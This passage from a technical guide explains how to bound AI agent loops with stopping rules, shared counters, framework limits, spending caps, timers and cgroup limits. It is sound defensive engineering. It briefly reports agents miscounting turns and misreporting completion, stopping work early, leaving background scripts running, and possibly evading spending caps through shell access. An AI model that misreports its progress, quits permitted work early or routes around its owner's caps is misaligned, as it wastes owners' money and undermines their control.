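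Moore wrote for email and did not consider instant messaging, so applying these rules to agents is an analogy. An agent that answers mail on its owner's behalf can adopt them almost unchanged, but the first rule would forbid any conversation between agents that are supposed to work together, because all their messages are automatic. Those agents can use a reply counter instead. The conversation starts with an allowance of, say, six messages, each message reduces it by one, and the agents stop replying when it reaches zero.

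The counter has to cover the whole conversation. If each message had its own limit of ten further rounds, the three agents in the shared channel could send 2,046 replies before reaching those limits. When the agents have different owners, each owner's program should keep its own count, since another owner's program may ignore or reset a shared one.

A closing message lets a conversation end before the counter runs out. It needs a fixed form, such as "Closed, no reply needed", and a rule that nobody answers it, even to say thank you. For a task like the one that Ash and Flux received, the owner could write:

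> Agree with Flux on a format for sharing notes. Check for a reply every five minutes and send no more than three messages. When you agree, send "Closed, no reply needed" and report the format to me. If you have not agreed after your third message, or Flux has been silent for an hour, close the conversation and tell me what is still open. Never answer a closing message.

Ash's announcements that it was done responding were closing messages too, but nothing enforced them. The program that calls the model has to enforce the rule by discarding messages to a closed conversation before they reach the model.

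### Coding agents that loop on purpose

In June 2026, a slogan spread among programmers who use agents: stop prompting the agent and design the loop that prompts it. This practice is called loop engineering. Its advocates want an agent to work for many turns without human input, so they have had to think about how it stops.

Macedo describes a well-made loop as a written specification with a trigger, a goal, a way to verify the result, a stopping rule and a memory kept on disk. The stopping rule should name each possible ending: success (the check passed), no-op (there was nothing to do), blocked (the loop needs something it cannot get), stalled (it has stopped making progress) and exhausted (it has used up its budget). An error or an exhausted budget never counts as success. In one of Macedo's examples, an agent writes tests for a directory of code and stops when they cover all of it, after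 two rounds without progress, or when it reaches a limit on turns.

Macedo also advises against building a loop when the result of one pass does not change what the agent does on the next, since a scheduled job that runs once each time is enough. Loops are also unsuitable for goals that rest on taste alone, because no check can establish that the agent has reached them. Nested loops need a combined limit, because ten passes that can each start a sub-task of ten passes allow 100 in total.

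Macedo classified all fifty loops in a public catalogue, the Loop Library. Of these, 74% had named endings, 70% relied mainly on a fixed test or a rule that software could apply, and 78% started only when a person launched them. Thirteen of the fifty had no named endings, even though they were published as examples to copy. One person did the classification, and the catalogue is not a random sample. Macedo did not run the loops or measure their cost, and a written ending may not work when the loop runs.

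One popular design, the Ralph loop, repeatedly feeds the agent the same prompt, each time with a fresh context, and keeps all progress in files. This avoids the growing resource use of a long conversation but doesn't limit the number of passes, so a Ralph loop needs a counter as much as any other loop.

Claude Code's /goal command lets the user set a condition for ending a task. After every turn, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and decides whether the condition holds. It can also end the run by judging the condition impossible. This model cannot run commands or open files, so it must rely on the first model's output. Anthropic recommends specifying one measurable end state and a way to prove it, such as a test command that finishes without errors. Claude Code also stops the loop if the agent goes several turns without using a tool.

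Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "stop after 20 turns". The second model applies this clause by reading the conversation, and no program counts the turns. The ZAICO Developers Blog's */goal 機能の挙動確認実験記録*, a Japanese developer's record of experiments with the command, shows this in a run that asked for the 26 letters of the alphabet, one per turn, "or stop after 3 turns". The run ended after the third letter, and the second model's output cited the clause and the three turns it had found in the conversation. The screen then showed the goal as achieved, although 23 letters were missing.

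The report was literally correct, because the user had joined the two conditions with "or", but it is an example of the confusion that Macedo's named endings are meant to prevent. A user who writes such a clause should ask the agent to state which condition ended the run. Anyone who needs a firm number of turns has to set it in software.

### When a rule stops useful work

Tight stopping rules also cause problems. A migration that needs 40 turns and stops at 30 may leave a system half converted, which can be worse than never starting. An agent that tracks its remaining turns may also settle for a poor answer when few are left.

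Agents can stop too early even without a tight stopping rule. Anthropic's guidance on loops says that Claude may end a task too soon if left to decide what is "good enough", and recommends a defined goal to prevent this. In the alphabet experiment, the main model reported after its second turn that it had reached the three-turn limit. The second model recounted and had it continue. When the developer repeated the test with a limit of five, the main model counted correctly. This evidence consists of one vendor's advice and two runs on versions of the program from May 2026, so it shows that premature stopping happens but not how often.

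A rule that stops an agent when it stalls will sometimes stop a healthy one, and the owner can estimate how often. Suppose a healthy agent makes visible progress in 70% of its rounds and the rounds are independent. A rule that stops it after two rounds in a row without visible progress will end about half of all ten-round jobs by mistake. A limit of three rounds cuts the share to about 16%, and a limit of four cuts it to about 4%. Raising the limit by one lets a stuck agent run only one round longer, so on slow work a limit of three or four is usually better than two.

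The owner can also make it easier to recover when a limit stops a task too early. An agent that keeps its progress in a file can resume where it left off, and a trial on a small part of the job shows roughly how many turns the whole job will need. When the allowance runs out, the agent should report what remains and ask for an extension. A person has to grant it, because a limit that the agent can raise by itself no longer guarantees that the task will end.

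## Finding loops without a limit in an agent's program

Some loops are in the program around the model, where a stopping rule written into the task has no effect. For example, if the code calls the model again whenever a reply is malformed, it will do so even if the task includes an instruction to "give up after three attempts". A programmer can find many of these loops by reading the code before the agent runs. An owner who doesn't write code can ask the developer about them.

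### How to review the code

The reviewer traces what can happen after each place where the program calls the model, runs a tool or starts another agent. Any path that leads back to the same place is a loop. For each loop, the reviewer checks what decides whether it repeats and whether a fixed limit covers that specific path.

A loop is easy to see when the programmer wrote it as a `while` statement. It can also arise from an error handler that tries again, a function that calls itself, or a tool that starts an agent with access to the same tool. Many developers use a framework, a library that supplies the agent's basic machinery. They declare which step follows which, and the framework makes the repeated calls, so the project's own code may have no `while` statement to search for.

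A counter that rises by one on every pass and stops the loop at ten is a fixed limit. A loop can run indefinitely if its exit depends only on model replies, tool results, errors or the state of an outside service, so these don't count as fixed limits.

A loop can run forever even if the code contains a limit, because the limit may apply to a different loop, restart on every pass, or be switched off.

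### A planner that retries until it gets a usable plan

Hou and colleagues confirmed one such failure in LiteRAG, a project on GitHub. Its planner requests a plan from a model and then parses the reply into data the program can use. Two nested loops repeat while the variable `success` is false.

| Lines | What the code does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Calls the model for a plan | The owner pays for a call |
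| 12–13 | Catches the error if the reply does not parse, and discards it | `success` stays false, so the code calls the model again |
| 20–21 | Sets `success` back to false if the program rejects a plan that did parse | Execution returns to the same model call |

No retry cap, timeout or token budget covers these paths. The code also discards the parsing error, so the owner may get no message explaining why the planner is still running.

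The planner needs a single counter that starts once per request, outside both loops, and rises with every model call. At six calls, for example, the planner could return the last reply and an error message. Limiting only the inner loop to three parsing attempts would leave the outer loop without a limit. Each rejected plan would start the inner loop again with three new attempts, so a model that kept writing readable but unacceptable plans could make calls without end.

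The same mistake occurs when an evaluator sends unsatisfactory work back to the agent that did it. A cap of 25 turns on the working agent limits each attempt, but the evaluator can still request any number of attempts.

### Why an exit that depends on the model is not a limit

The planner's loop has an exit, since it ends when the model writes an acceptable plan. That probably happens quickly on most requests. If the model fails on each pass with probability q, and the passes are independent, the chance that the loop is still running after n passes is

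q^n

If q, the chance that a pass fails, is 0.5, about one request in 1,000 goes beyond ten passes. If q is 0.99, about 90% go beyond ten and 37% go beyond 100. A developer who tests ordinary requests learns q only for those requests. An unusual document might make the model fail every time, particularly if the code keeps sending the same prompt. In that case q is 1 and the loop never ends unless the code limits it. A cap of ten calls ends the loop whatever the value of q.

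A virtual assistant that the chipmaker NVIDIA published as a blueprint for developers had a similar loop. The loop starts at line 2 with no limit on how many times it can repeat. The code gives the model its tools at line 5 and calls the model at lines 9–13. Lines 15–18 check whether the reply contains a tool request or usable text. If it does, the loop ends. Otherwise, lines 19–21 add the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and the loop repeats.

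The conversation grows on every pass, so the context window may eventually end the loop, but this could take a very long time. If each pass adds a ten-token message, filling a 200,000-token window takes up to 20,000 passes. The provider would then return an error, which ends the loop only if no other code catches the error and retries.

Counting a loop without a limit as a failure is strict, because the loop may never have caused trouble. But it is reasonable for an agent that runs unattended, since a counter takes a few lines of code and nobody can cap the bill without one.

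### A search of 6,549 projects

Hou and colleagues searched public Python projects for infinite agentic loops. They looked for repeated calls to models, tools and other agents, and for repeated additions to something that the loop's next pass uses, such as the conversation history.

The analyser IAL-Scan reads code without running it. It first lists the model and tool calls, loops, exits, limits and additions to stored text. It then adds the connections that a framework would make at run time, such as a tool result going back to the model or one agent handing work to another. It builds a graph from these and searches for groups of steps that execution can leave and re-enter. It filters out harmless loops, such as those that read through pages of results.

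For each remaining loop, IAL-Scan determines what controls the repetition and whether a limit covers it. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviews ambiguous cases. It can remove a case from the list if the code supports its reason, but it cannot add one.

The 6,549 projects were applications built with any of eight frameworks, and each had at least one star, GitHub's form of bookmark. Together they contained 33.4 million lines of Python. IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects and reduced them to 74 reports. Two of the researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 68 (91.9%) as failures, in 47 projects. In the six false alarms, the loop was real but had a limit in a form that the analyser could not recognise, such as a step counter outside the loop body.

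| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Retries top the list, although programmers usually add them to make software more reliable. In 19 of the 68 failures, the loop also enlarged the stored conversation or workflow data, which makes later passes use more resources. LangGraph and AutoGen together accounted for 45 of the failures, but they are not necessarily riskier than the other six frameworks, because the count also depends on how many projects use each one.

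**Using a coding agent as the reviewer.** Hou and colleagues gave the 264 projects with candidate loops to OpenAI's Codex, also running GPT-5.5, with a limit of three minutes per project. Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures. It raised 140 alerts, and nearly all of the other 90 were false alarms. It used about 142,000 tokens per project, compared with 4,200 for IAL-Scan, and hit the time limit or an error in 75 projects. When GPT-5.5 read files one at a time without an agent program, it found only 23 of the failures and raised 183 alerts.

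This comparison favours IAL-Scan, because the 68 failures were its own confirmed findings and Codex might have found more with more time. When the researchers checked the alerts that only the other two methods had raised, they found seven real failures that IAL-Scan had missed. IAL-Scan had found 68 of the 75 known failures, or 91%, and there may be others that no method found. For an owner without a specialised analyser, a coding agent is still useful as a second check, provided that someone verifies its alerts and does not take a lack of alerts to mean the program is safe.

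A clean result from IAL-Scan doesn't guarantee that a program has no loops without a limit, either. In three identical runs, its code analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time, but the model that filters them kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real failures. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, as the filter, only 41 remained.

The 47 affected projects are about 0.7% of those searched, but this does not show how likely an agent is to run away, because Hou and colleagues confirmed the failures by reading code and did not measure how often the loops ran on in use. The sample excludes private programs, other languages and other frameworks, and the analyser has only limited support for custom schedulers. It also does not cover repetition without progress that the code's structure does not reveal, which only monitoring during the run can catch.

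### What the frameworks' limits count

Most agent frameworks already provide limits, but the same number means different things in each.

| Framework | Limit | What it counts | Default | When a run exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Recursion limit | Super-steps, each of which can contain many parallel actions | 25 | The program raises an error |
| LangChain agents | Model-call and tool-call limits | Individual calls | Optional additions | The run can end normally |
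| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | Passes through the agent loop, normally one model call each | 10 | The program raises an error or returns a prepared answer |

**LangGraph and LangChain.** The company LangChain makes both. Its *Graph API overview* gives a default limit of 25 super-steps for the JavaScript version of LangGraph, and one of its Python reference pages gives the same figure. A super-step is one scheduler tick, shared by all actions that run in parallel. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a forum user called nirgi described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50. Another user explained from the source code that each model call takes one super-step and each round of tool calls takes one more, however many calls it contains.

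A simple agent that makes n model calls therefore uses about 2n super-steps, so the default limit allows 12 calls. Extra steps before or after each call reduce that number. The recursion limit does not cap the tool calls within a round. LangGraph can start one copy of a step for every item in a list, so a list of 1,000 items could trigger 1,000 model calls in a single super-step. The separate limits on model and tool calls are better for controlling cost, with the recursion limit as a backup.

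LangGraph's recursion limit also does not stop an ordinary loop inside one step of a workflow. If the LiteRAG planner ran as a single step, all its retries would count as one super-step. Since version 1.2, released in May 2026, the Python edition can put a time limit on some kinds of step. According to LangChain's *Changelog* (2026), this limit applies to a single attempt, after which the retry policy takes effect. Three attempts with a ten-minute limit can therefore take half an hour, plus any waiting between attempts. A developer can instead choose an idle limit, but it restarts whenever the step makes progress.

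Reaching the recursion limit can lose work, because the program raises an error instead of returning its normal result. If the program saved checkpoints, the caller can recover the unfinished run and continue it with a higher limit. This is useful for a long migration, but if code does it automatically after every error, the limit no longer stops an endless loop.

The limit in force may also differ from the one the developer wrote. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, the developer rkauf reports that a limit of 100 worked locally, but the deployed program still stopped at 25. A deployed limit higher than the intended one would waste more resources. According to LangChain's *withConfig*, a value set on the agent is only a default, and a value passed at the start of a run overrides it. A developer can quickly check the limit by setting it to three in the deployed program, giving the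 program a task that needs more steps, and confirming that it stops.

Developers who hit the limit on legitimate work will want to raise it. LangChain's troubleshooting advice is to check for an unintended cycle, or to pass a higher value if the workflow is complex. Its example uses 1,000, which allows the simple agent about 500 model calls instead of 12. With the 5,000 fixed tokens, 1,000 new tokens per turn and $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, the maximum input cost rises from $0.69 to about $639, before caching and compaction.

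**OpenAI Agents SDK.** OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the usual agent loop, which continues with the new agent when one agent hands the task to another. Documentation published by Tessl gives the default limit as ten passes, and newer versions of the SDK let a developer switch the limit off. If a run exceeds the limit, the program raises an error unless the developer has supplied a function that returns a prepared answer. One developer reported in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* that the error left no way to retrieve the results so far, and that another attempt ended in the same error.

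The limit of ten passes applies to each run separately, and a chat program normally starts a new run for each incoming message. Two agents that answer each other could therefore continue indefinitely without any run reaching the limit, unless a counter limits replies across the whole conversation.

**CrewAI and AutoGen.** CrewAI caps iterations with `max_iter`. Hou and colleagues also cite a user's report of an endless loop when CrewAI agents could delegate work to one another, so a reviewer should check whether the cap covers delegation as well as each agent's own work. AutoGen can end a conversation after a set number of turns or when a message meets a termination condition. A condition that waits for a model to write a closing phrase has the same weakness as the planner's exit, so it also needs a turn limit. In both frameworks, setting limits explicitly in the code is safer than relying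 on defaults that may change between versions.

### How limits multiply

Several small limits can add up to a large allowance when one operates inside another. Suppose that a main agent starts five sub-agents, each with a limit of 25 turns, and that the code tries every model call up to three times. The sub-agents can make

5 × 25 × 3 = 375 calls

although no single setting is higher than 25. If the retry setting counts only the attempts after the first, as some do, three retries mean four attempts and the total is 500.

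On the same assumptions as before, one 25-turn run sends 450,000 input tokens. Five runs send 2.25 million and cost $11.25. If the replies arrived but failed to parse, the provider would charge for all three attempts at every call, and the cost would rise to $33.75.

This calculation assumes that the main agent starts its sub-agents only once. If it can start five on each of its 25 turns, there can be 125 sub-agents, which can make 9,375 calls. The main agent can make up to 75 more calls itself, which brings the maximum input cost to about $850. If sub-agents could start their own sub-agents, the total would multiply again.

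To find the true maximum number of model calls, a reviewer has to follow the longest chain from the owner's request down to a model call and multiply the limits along it. Lowering one of those limits helps, but a single budget for the whole request is easier to check. If that budget is 60 calls, every agent and every retry draws on the same 60, and a new sub-agent gets a share of what remains instead of a fresh 25. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks supply such budgets by default and apply them along the entire feedback path. Until frameworks do this, the developer has to pass the shared counter to every part of the program that can call the model.

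## Setting limits on tokens, money, time and machine resources

A shared counter limits the number of calls a request can make, but not what they cost. In the earlier hundred-turn example, the first call sends 6,000 tokens and the last sends 105,000. To limit the bill, the owner has to cap tokens or money as well as turns. Some runaways hardly use the model, such as an agent waiting for a command that has hung, or a script the agent left running. Stopping these requires limits on time and on the machine's processor and memory use.

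### Where a spending cap can apply

| What the cap covers | Who enforces it | What it misses | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call: maximum length of the reply | The model provider | The input, and the number of calls | During the reply |
| One run: tokens or money | The agent program | Other runs, and any retry or sub-agent that the program doesn't count | Before the next call, or one call late |
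| One user, project or key: money per month, or tokens per minute | The provider | Use through another project or key | Monthly caps act after a short delay |
| The account: money per month, or a prepaid balance | The provider | Use at other providers | After a short delay, and for every agent on the account |

Limiting the length of replies does little to reduce the total bill. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems and found that input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching.

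The cap on a run usually takes effect first, but it works only if the agent program counts correctly. An agent with unrestricted shell access might also get around it by changing the program's settings or calling the model from its own script. The provider's caps still apply in these cases because the provider counts calls on its own servers, but they stop everything that shares the cap. An owner who gives each agent a separate project can cut off one runaway agent without stopping the others.

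A cap on tokens per minute limits how fast an agent can spend, which gives the owner more time to react, but it doesn't limit the total. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend* describes how to set such a cap for each project. At 50,000 tokens a minute, an agent can still use 72 million tokens in a day, which would cost $360 at the price assumed earlier.

### Alerts, hard limits and reservations

An alert sends a message and lets the agent continue. Other controls check spending after each call and refuse the next one once the total has passed the limit, so the call that crosses the limit is still charged. With a reservation, the program estimates the most a call could cost before making it. If the budget can't cover that amount, the program refuses the call. Otherwise it subtracts the amount from the budget and returns the unused part when the reply arrives.

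OpenAI offers both spending alerts and hard limits. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, traffic continues after an alert, but further requests return an error once a hard limit is reached. Enforcement is not instantaneous, so spending can slightly exceed the limit, by an amount that depends on the agent's speed. An agent that makes ten calls a minute with 100,000 tokens of context spends an extra $5 for each minute of delay. With the 50,000-token cap from the last example, a minute of delay adds at most 25 cents.

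Requests blocked by a spending limit return error 429, which providers also use when a program sends requests too quickly. Many programs respond by waiting and trying again. OpenAI adds a more specific code for a spending limit, and the agent program should stop retrying when it receives that code. Otherwise it may keep retrying until the month ends or someone raises the limit.

An organisation's limit and a project's limit can both apply. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that anyone with permission to manage these limits can raise or remove them. OpenAI also sets a maximum monthly use for each organisation, but this protects the owner poorly because OpenAI automatically moves the organisation to a higher tier with a higher maximum as its spending grows.

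For company subscriptions, OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a pool of credits that all users share. When the pool is empty, a separate limit determines whether use can continue at extra cost. Limits for individual users and the cap for the whole workspace apply independently, so an administrator has to check both.

Owners should test a hard limit before relying on it, because OpenAI's controls appear to have changed more than once. When project caps appeared in May 2024, the programmer Willison (2024) quoted OpenAI's statement that requests above the cap "will be rejected". Users of OpenAI's forum later described weaker limits. In *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, one quotes a description of the monthly budget as a soft threshold. In *Project limits not being respected*, another says support staff confirmed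 that project limits only sent notifications. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a third reports $1,800 of spending under a $1,000 cap, and users disagree about whether hard limits had been working until days before. These claims are unverified, and OpenAI's current documentation describes hard limits. An owner can check by setting a limit of a dollar or two on a test project and sending requests until OpenAI rejects one.

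### A $1,000 weekend

A prepaid balance caps spending because calls stop when the money runs out, but automatic top-ups remove that cap. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, found that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost him $1,000. Mint, citing his interview with Fortune, reports that his account refilled in steps of $1,000 and charged his card each time without requiring his approval again. Many of his staff have spending limits and need approval to exceed them, but he had no limit.

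Jenkins blamed part of the cost on the agent's mistakes and part on conversations that had drifted off task. He did not say how much of the work was useful, so the case is clearer evidence of a missing limit than of runaway use. Smaller top-ups would not have solved the problem, since the Semafor editor's account refilled $5 at a time and he still lost almost $500. An owner should turn off top-ups for unattended agents or, if the provider allows it, set a monthly maximum for them.

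IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* describes how some companies control AI spending. The software company Domino Data Lab gives each employee a monthly token budget, which employees can extend through what its security chief calls a "self-approval mechanism". That makes people notice their spending, but it would not limit an agent. Ramp, which makes expense software, bans the most capable models from certain tasks that loop overnight, such as a daily news briefing.

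### A catalogue of overspending

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding a budget or running up unintended costs, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects between 2023 and early 2026. The largest loss a user reported was about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days because Claude Code was stuck in a loop, repeatedly compacting its context.

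Khan added 47 related entries, such as requests for a spending limit that a framework lacked, and sorted all 110 by mechanism.

| Mechanism | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that the program failed to show or count correctly | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget control in the framework | 12 |
| Fan-out to sub-agents | 11 |
| Settings that the program silently ignored | 6 |
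| Images and other media that used unexpectedly many tokens | 6 |

Retries rank first both here and in the code search by Hou and colleagues, although the methods were very different. This agreement makes it more likely that retries are a common cause, but neither source can show how common they are.

Khan chose projects and reports partly because they mentioned budget failures, so the catalogue cannot show what share of agents overspend. It also leaves out closed products and incidents nobody reported publicly. A second person classified the entries independently. The two agreed closely on whether an entry was a bug or a feature request, but only moderately on its mechanism (Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Several entries fit more than one mechanism, so the counts in the table are rough. Khan is the only author, and the paper promotes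 Khan's own budget software.

The catalogue shows that the failure recurs across independent projects. When developers fixed the bug, they often did so within days, but by then it had already cost someone money.

### Five agents and one dollar

Suppose that five sub-agents share a budget with $1 left. Each reads the balance, finds enough money and starts a call that costs $0.80. The program records the spending only when the replies arrive. By then the calls have cost $4, and the request is $3 over budget even though every agent checked first. In general, n agents that each spend c from a remaining balance of r overspend by

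n·c − r

whenever the result is positive. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which operation finishes first.

A lock prevents this by making the program finish one agent's check and reservation before it starts the next. The first agent reserves $0.80, which leaves $0.20, so the program refuses the other four.

Khan tested this with three parallel sub-agents and a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units. Without a lock, all three calls went ahead and cost 69 units in total, exceeding the budget in all 30 runs. With a counter that used a lock and reservations, spending stayed within the budget in all 30 runs. Khan had set the model to give nearly the same output every time, so the 30 runs amount to one demonstration repeated. They confirm that parallel calls can overspend a budget in this way, but they don't measure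 how often it happens in use.

In this test, the safeguard blocked a call that would have fit within the budget. The program reserved 31 units for each call. Two reservations would have exceeded the budget at 62 units, so it allowed only one agent to run, even though two real calls would have used 46. Splitting the budget into equal shares of 20 units was stricter, and no agent could start. When Khan raised the total to 100, each share covered a reservation, and all three agents finished, using 69 units in total.

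The experiment also compared programming languages. Khan's software uses a feature of Rust that makes the compiler reject code in which two agents hold the same budget. A correctly locked counter in Python worked just as well, so an owner doesn't need Rust, although it does protect against a programmer forgetting the lock.

### What reservations cost and what they miss

The default method in Khan's software reserves roughly four to six times what calls actually cost, because it has to assume a long reply and a high token count. This wastes little when an agent makes one call at a time, because the program returns the unused money after each call. With a $10 budget, calls that cost $0.10 and reservations of $0.50, the program refuses a call only when less than $0.50 remains, so the agent makes 96 calls and leaves $0.40 unspent.

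Parallel agents are affected far more. Twenty of them reserve the whole $10 at once, even though their calls cost $2 in total, so a twenty-first has to wait. Asking the provider for an exact input token count brings the reservation close to the real cost, but in Khan's tests this added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. That delay is probably acceptable for an agent that already takes several seconds per turn.

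In a separate comparison on a task that triggered retries, Khan set a cap of 2 cents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, with limits on steps or turns, exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, as did two tools that count spending after each call, while Khan's reservations never exceeded it. Such a small cap exaggerates the difference, because a single call can use up much of it. With a $10 budget and a single agent, checking after each call usually results in overspending by cents. Reservations are worth the effort when calls are expensive, when many agents share a budget, or when spending must not exceed the limit.

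Hidden reasoning is harder to reserve for. Reasoning models write text before the answer, and the provider charges for it even though the user may never see it. Khan estimates that this text is 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply, so a 500-token answer could cost as much as one of 25,000 tokens. Khan also warns that the usual limit on reply length may not cover hidden reasoning. Some providers have a separate setting for how much a model reasons. An owner should set that first, then check a few real bills before choosing how much to reserve.

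Any counter on the owner's side also relies on the provider's usage reports, which are sometimes incomplete. If a program cancels a reply halfway through, the final usage figure may never arrive. Khan simulated a provider that reported half of the real use. Two thirds of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap, and the average overrun across all sessions was 14%. When the provider reported only a fifth of the real use, every session exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. Comparing the counter with the real bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%. For most owners, a weekly comparison with the invoice and a hard limit at the provider are more practical.

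### Choosing a cap from past runs

Setting a cap too low interrupts agents that are working normally, but raising it lets a runaway agent waste more. Past runs are the best guide to choosing the limit, because people and models both estimate token use badly. Bai and colleagues found that 7% of tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use was weak to moderate, at 0.39 or less.

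Costs also vary when nothing about the task has changed. The most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. One trial run is therefore not enough. If an owner has recorded n healthy runs and the task stays the same, the chance that the next healthy run costs more than all of them is

1/(n + 1)

That is 17% after five runs and 2.4% after 40.

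Suppose 40 runs of a daily task had a median cost of $1.20, and 38 of them cost $3 or less. The owner could set an alert at $3, which about one healthy run in 20 will trigger, and a cap 50% higher, at $4.50. The owner should base these limits only on runs that finished by themselves, because runs cut off by an earlier cap cost less than they otherwise would have, and including them would make the new cap lower.

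Raising the cap by 50% is usually worth the money. If 5% of healthy runs need more than $3 and 1% need more than $4.50, then in 1,000 healthy runs a $3 cap interrupts 50 and wastes $150, while a $4.50 cap interrupts 10 and wastes $45. Each runaway costs $1.50 more under the higher cap, so the higher cap is cheaper unless there are more than 70 runaways for every 1,000 healthy runs. Counting the value of the finished work would raise that threshold.

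A cap far above the usual cost is harder to justify. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy tended to stop improving beyond a moderate cost, and that agents in the expensive runs viewed and edited the same files more often. This is a pattern across many runs, though, and an individual run that succeeds at high cost would still have failed under a lower cap.

The owner also needs a monthly cap in case runs keep reaching their individual limits. If the daily task costs $1.50 on average, a normal month costs $45, but 30 runs that each hit their limit would cost $135. A monthly cap of $70 leaves room for five such runs and stops the agent if they continue.

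A new task has no records of earlier runs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows how an inexpensive probe can predict the cost of a coding task, and finds that describing the task more carefully substantially reduces token use in some cases. An owner can set a low cap and approve extensions by hand until a few runs have finished.

### What should happen at the cap

The model can't summarise its work once the provider starts rejecting calls, so the run's own spending cap should take effect before the provider's limit and leave enough money for a last turn. With 105,000 tokens of context, that turn costs about 53 cents in input alone, so under a $4.50 cap the program should end ordinary work at about $3.90. It can then call the model once more with only the tool for writing to the progress file.

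The final report should state which limit ended the run, how much the run cost, what is finished, what remains, and whether any background programs are still running. The agent should update its progress file as it works, because a crash leaves no time for a last turn. The program can send the owner a short fixed message without using the model. It should not restart the run automatically.

### Time limits

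Each command needs its own time limit, and so does each call to the model, in case the provider never answers. The whole run needs one too. A coding agent might have limits of five minutes per command, two minutes per model call and 30 minutes for the run.

These figures also have to come from experience. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 runs of Claude Code on software repair tasks, using two models. The median run took about eight minutes. One task, repeated three times, took 222, 259 and 402 seconds. A 30-minute limit would be almost four times the median, which leaves room for such variation.

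The timer that enforces a time limit has to run outside the agent, because a frozen program cannot check its own clock. It also has to stop everything the agent started, because a test or script may keep running after the main program ends. Time limits cannot replace spending caps, because a fast agent with sub-agents can spend a lot in a few minutes.

### Processor, memory and number of processes

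Linux can put a program and everything it starts into a control group, then measure and limit the resources the group uses. Containers, which give a program its own isolated set of files, rely on this feature. Four settings matter most for an agent.

| Setting | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `cpu.max` | Processor time in each short period | The group runs more slowly |
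| `memory.high` | Working memory, softly | The system slows the group and tries to free memory |
| `memory.max` | Working memory, firmly | The system kills a process if it cannot free enough |
| `pids.max` | Number of processes | New processes fail to start |

These limits also cover programs that the agent leaves in the background. Ash's two monitoring scripts would have counted towards them, and stopping the container would have ended both. Neither the limits nor stopping the container would affect a script that the agent started outside it, for example through the host machine's scheduler, so the agent should not have administrator rights on the host.

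Agents need memory in short bursts. Zheng and colleagues found that Claude Code itself used about 185 MB, while tests and software installation pushed the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and sometimes higher, for one or two seconds at a time. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB. A `memory.max` limit based on the average would kill the agent's tests and might kill the agent too.

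A company that reserves 4 GB of memory for each agent can fit only 32 agents on a 128 GB machine, and most of that memory is idle nearly all the time. Someone running one agent can set the limit above the highest measured peak, because a limit, unlike a reservation, does not take memory away from other programs until the agent uses it. The limit should still leave enough memory for the rest of the system.

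The processor was much less of a constraint. The agents used an average of 13% of one processor core with one model and 8% with the other. A limit of one or two cores would slow some tests but would stop a script stuck in a tight loop from making the whole machine unresponsive.

Repeated tests make it harder to choose a memory limit. In 85% of runs with one model and 97% with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in succession, and in one case 56 times. Some of these repetitions left memory in use, up to 502 MB, so a limit that allows the first test may stop a later one. At these rates, three repetitions of a test are normal for a coding agent and don't by themselves indicate a runaway.

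Killing the agent to free memory loses the conversation held in its working memory, and the new run may take a different approach. Zheng and colleagues found that starting up again took 31–48% of a task's total time. They recommend slowing or freezing processes first, since a frozen process keeps its state and can continue later. Their prototype puts each shell command into its own control group, so the system can stop an oversized test without stopping the agent. It then reports the memory use to the agent and suggests a smaller test.

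They tested only part of this, by replaying recorded memory use from three runs together on a machine with too little memory for all of them. The system killed one run without the prototype, but all three finished with it, and the one with priority took 2.8% longer. The prototype needs a modified Linux kernel and has not been tried on live agents, so ordinary container limits are the realistic choice for now. An owner can get some of the benefit by running heavy tests in a second container with its own limit.

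### Telling the agent how much is left

A program can add the remaining budget to the agent's context on every turn. The evidence suggests this changes how some agents work but does not reliably keep them within the budget.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that search agents told how much budget remained chose their strategies accordingly and got better results with fewer resources. An agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without that information tried one direct search after another until it had used up its budget, and then gave a wrong answer.

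*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stay within a stated budget when nothing forces them to. The study used two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on tasks in simulated apps. Every turn included the total and remaining budget. The larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of the attempts. It solved 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller model solved 19%.

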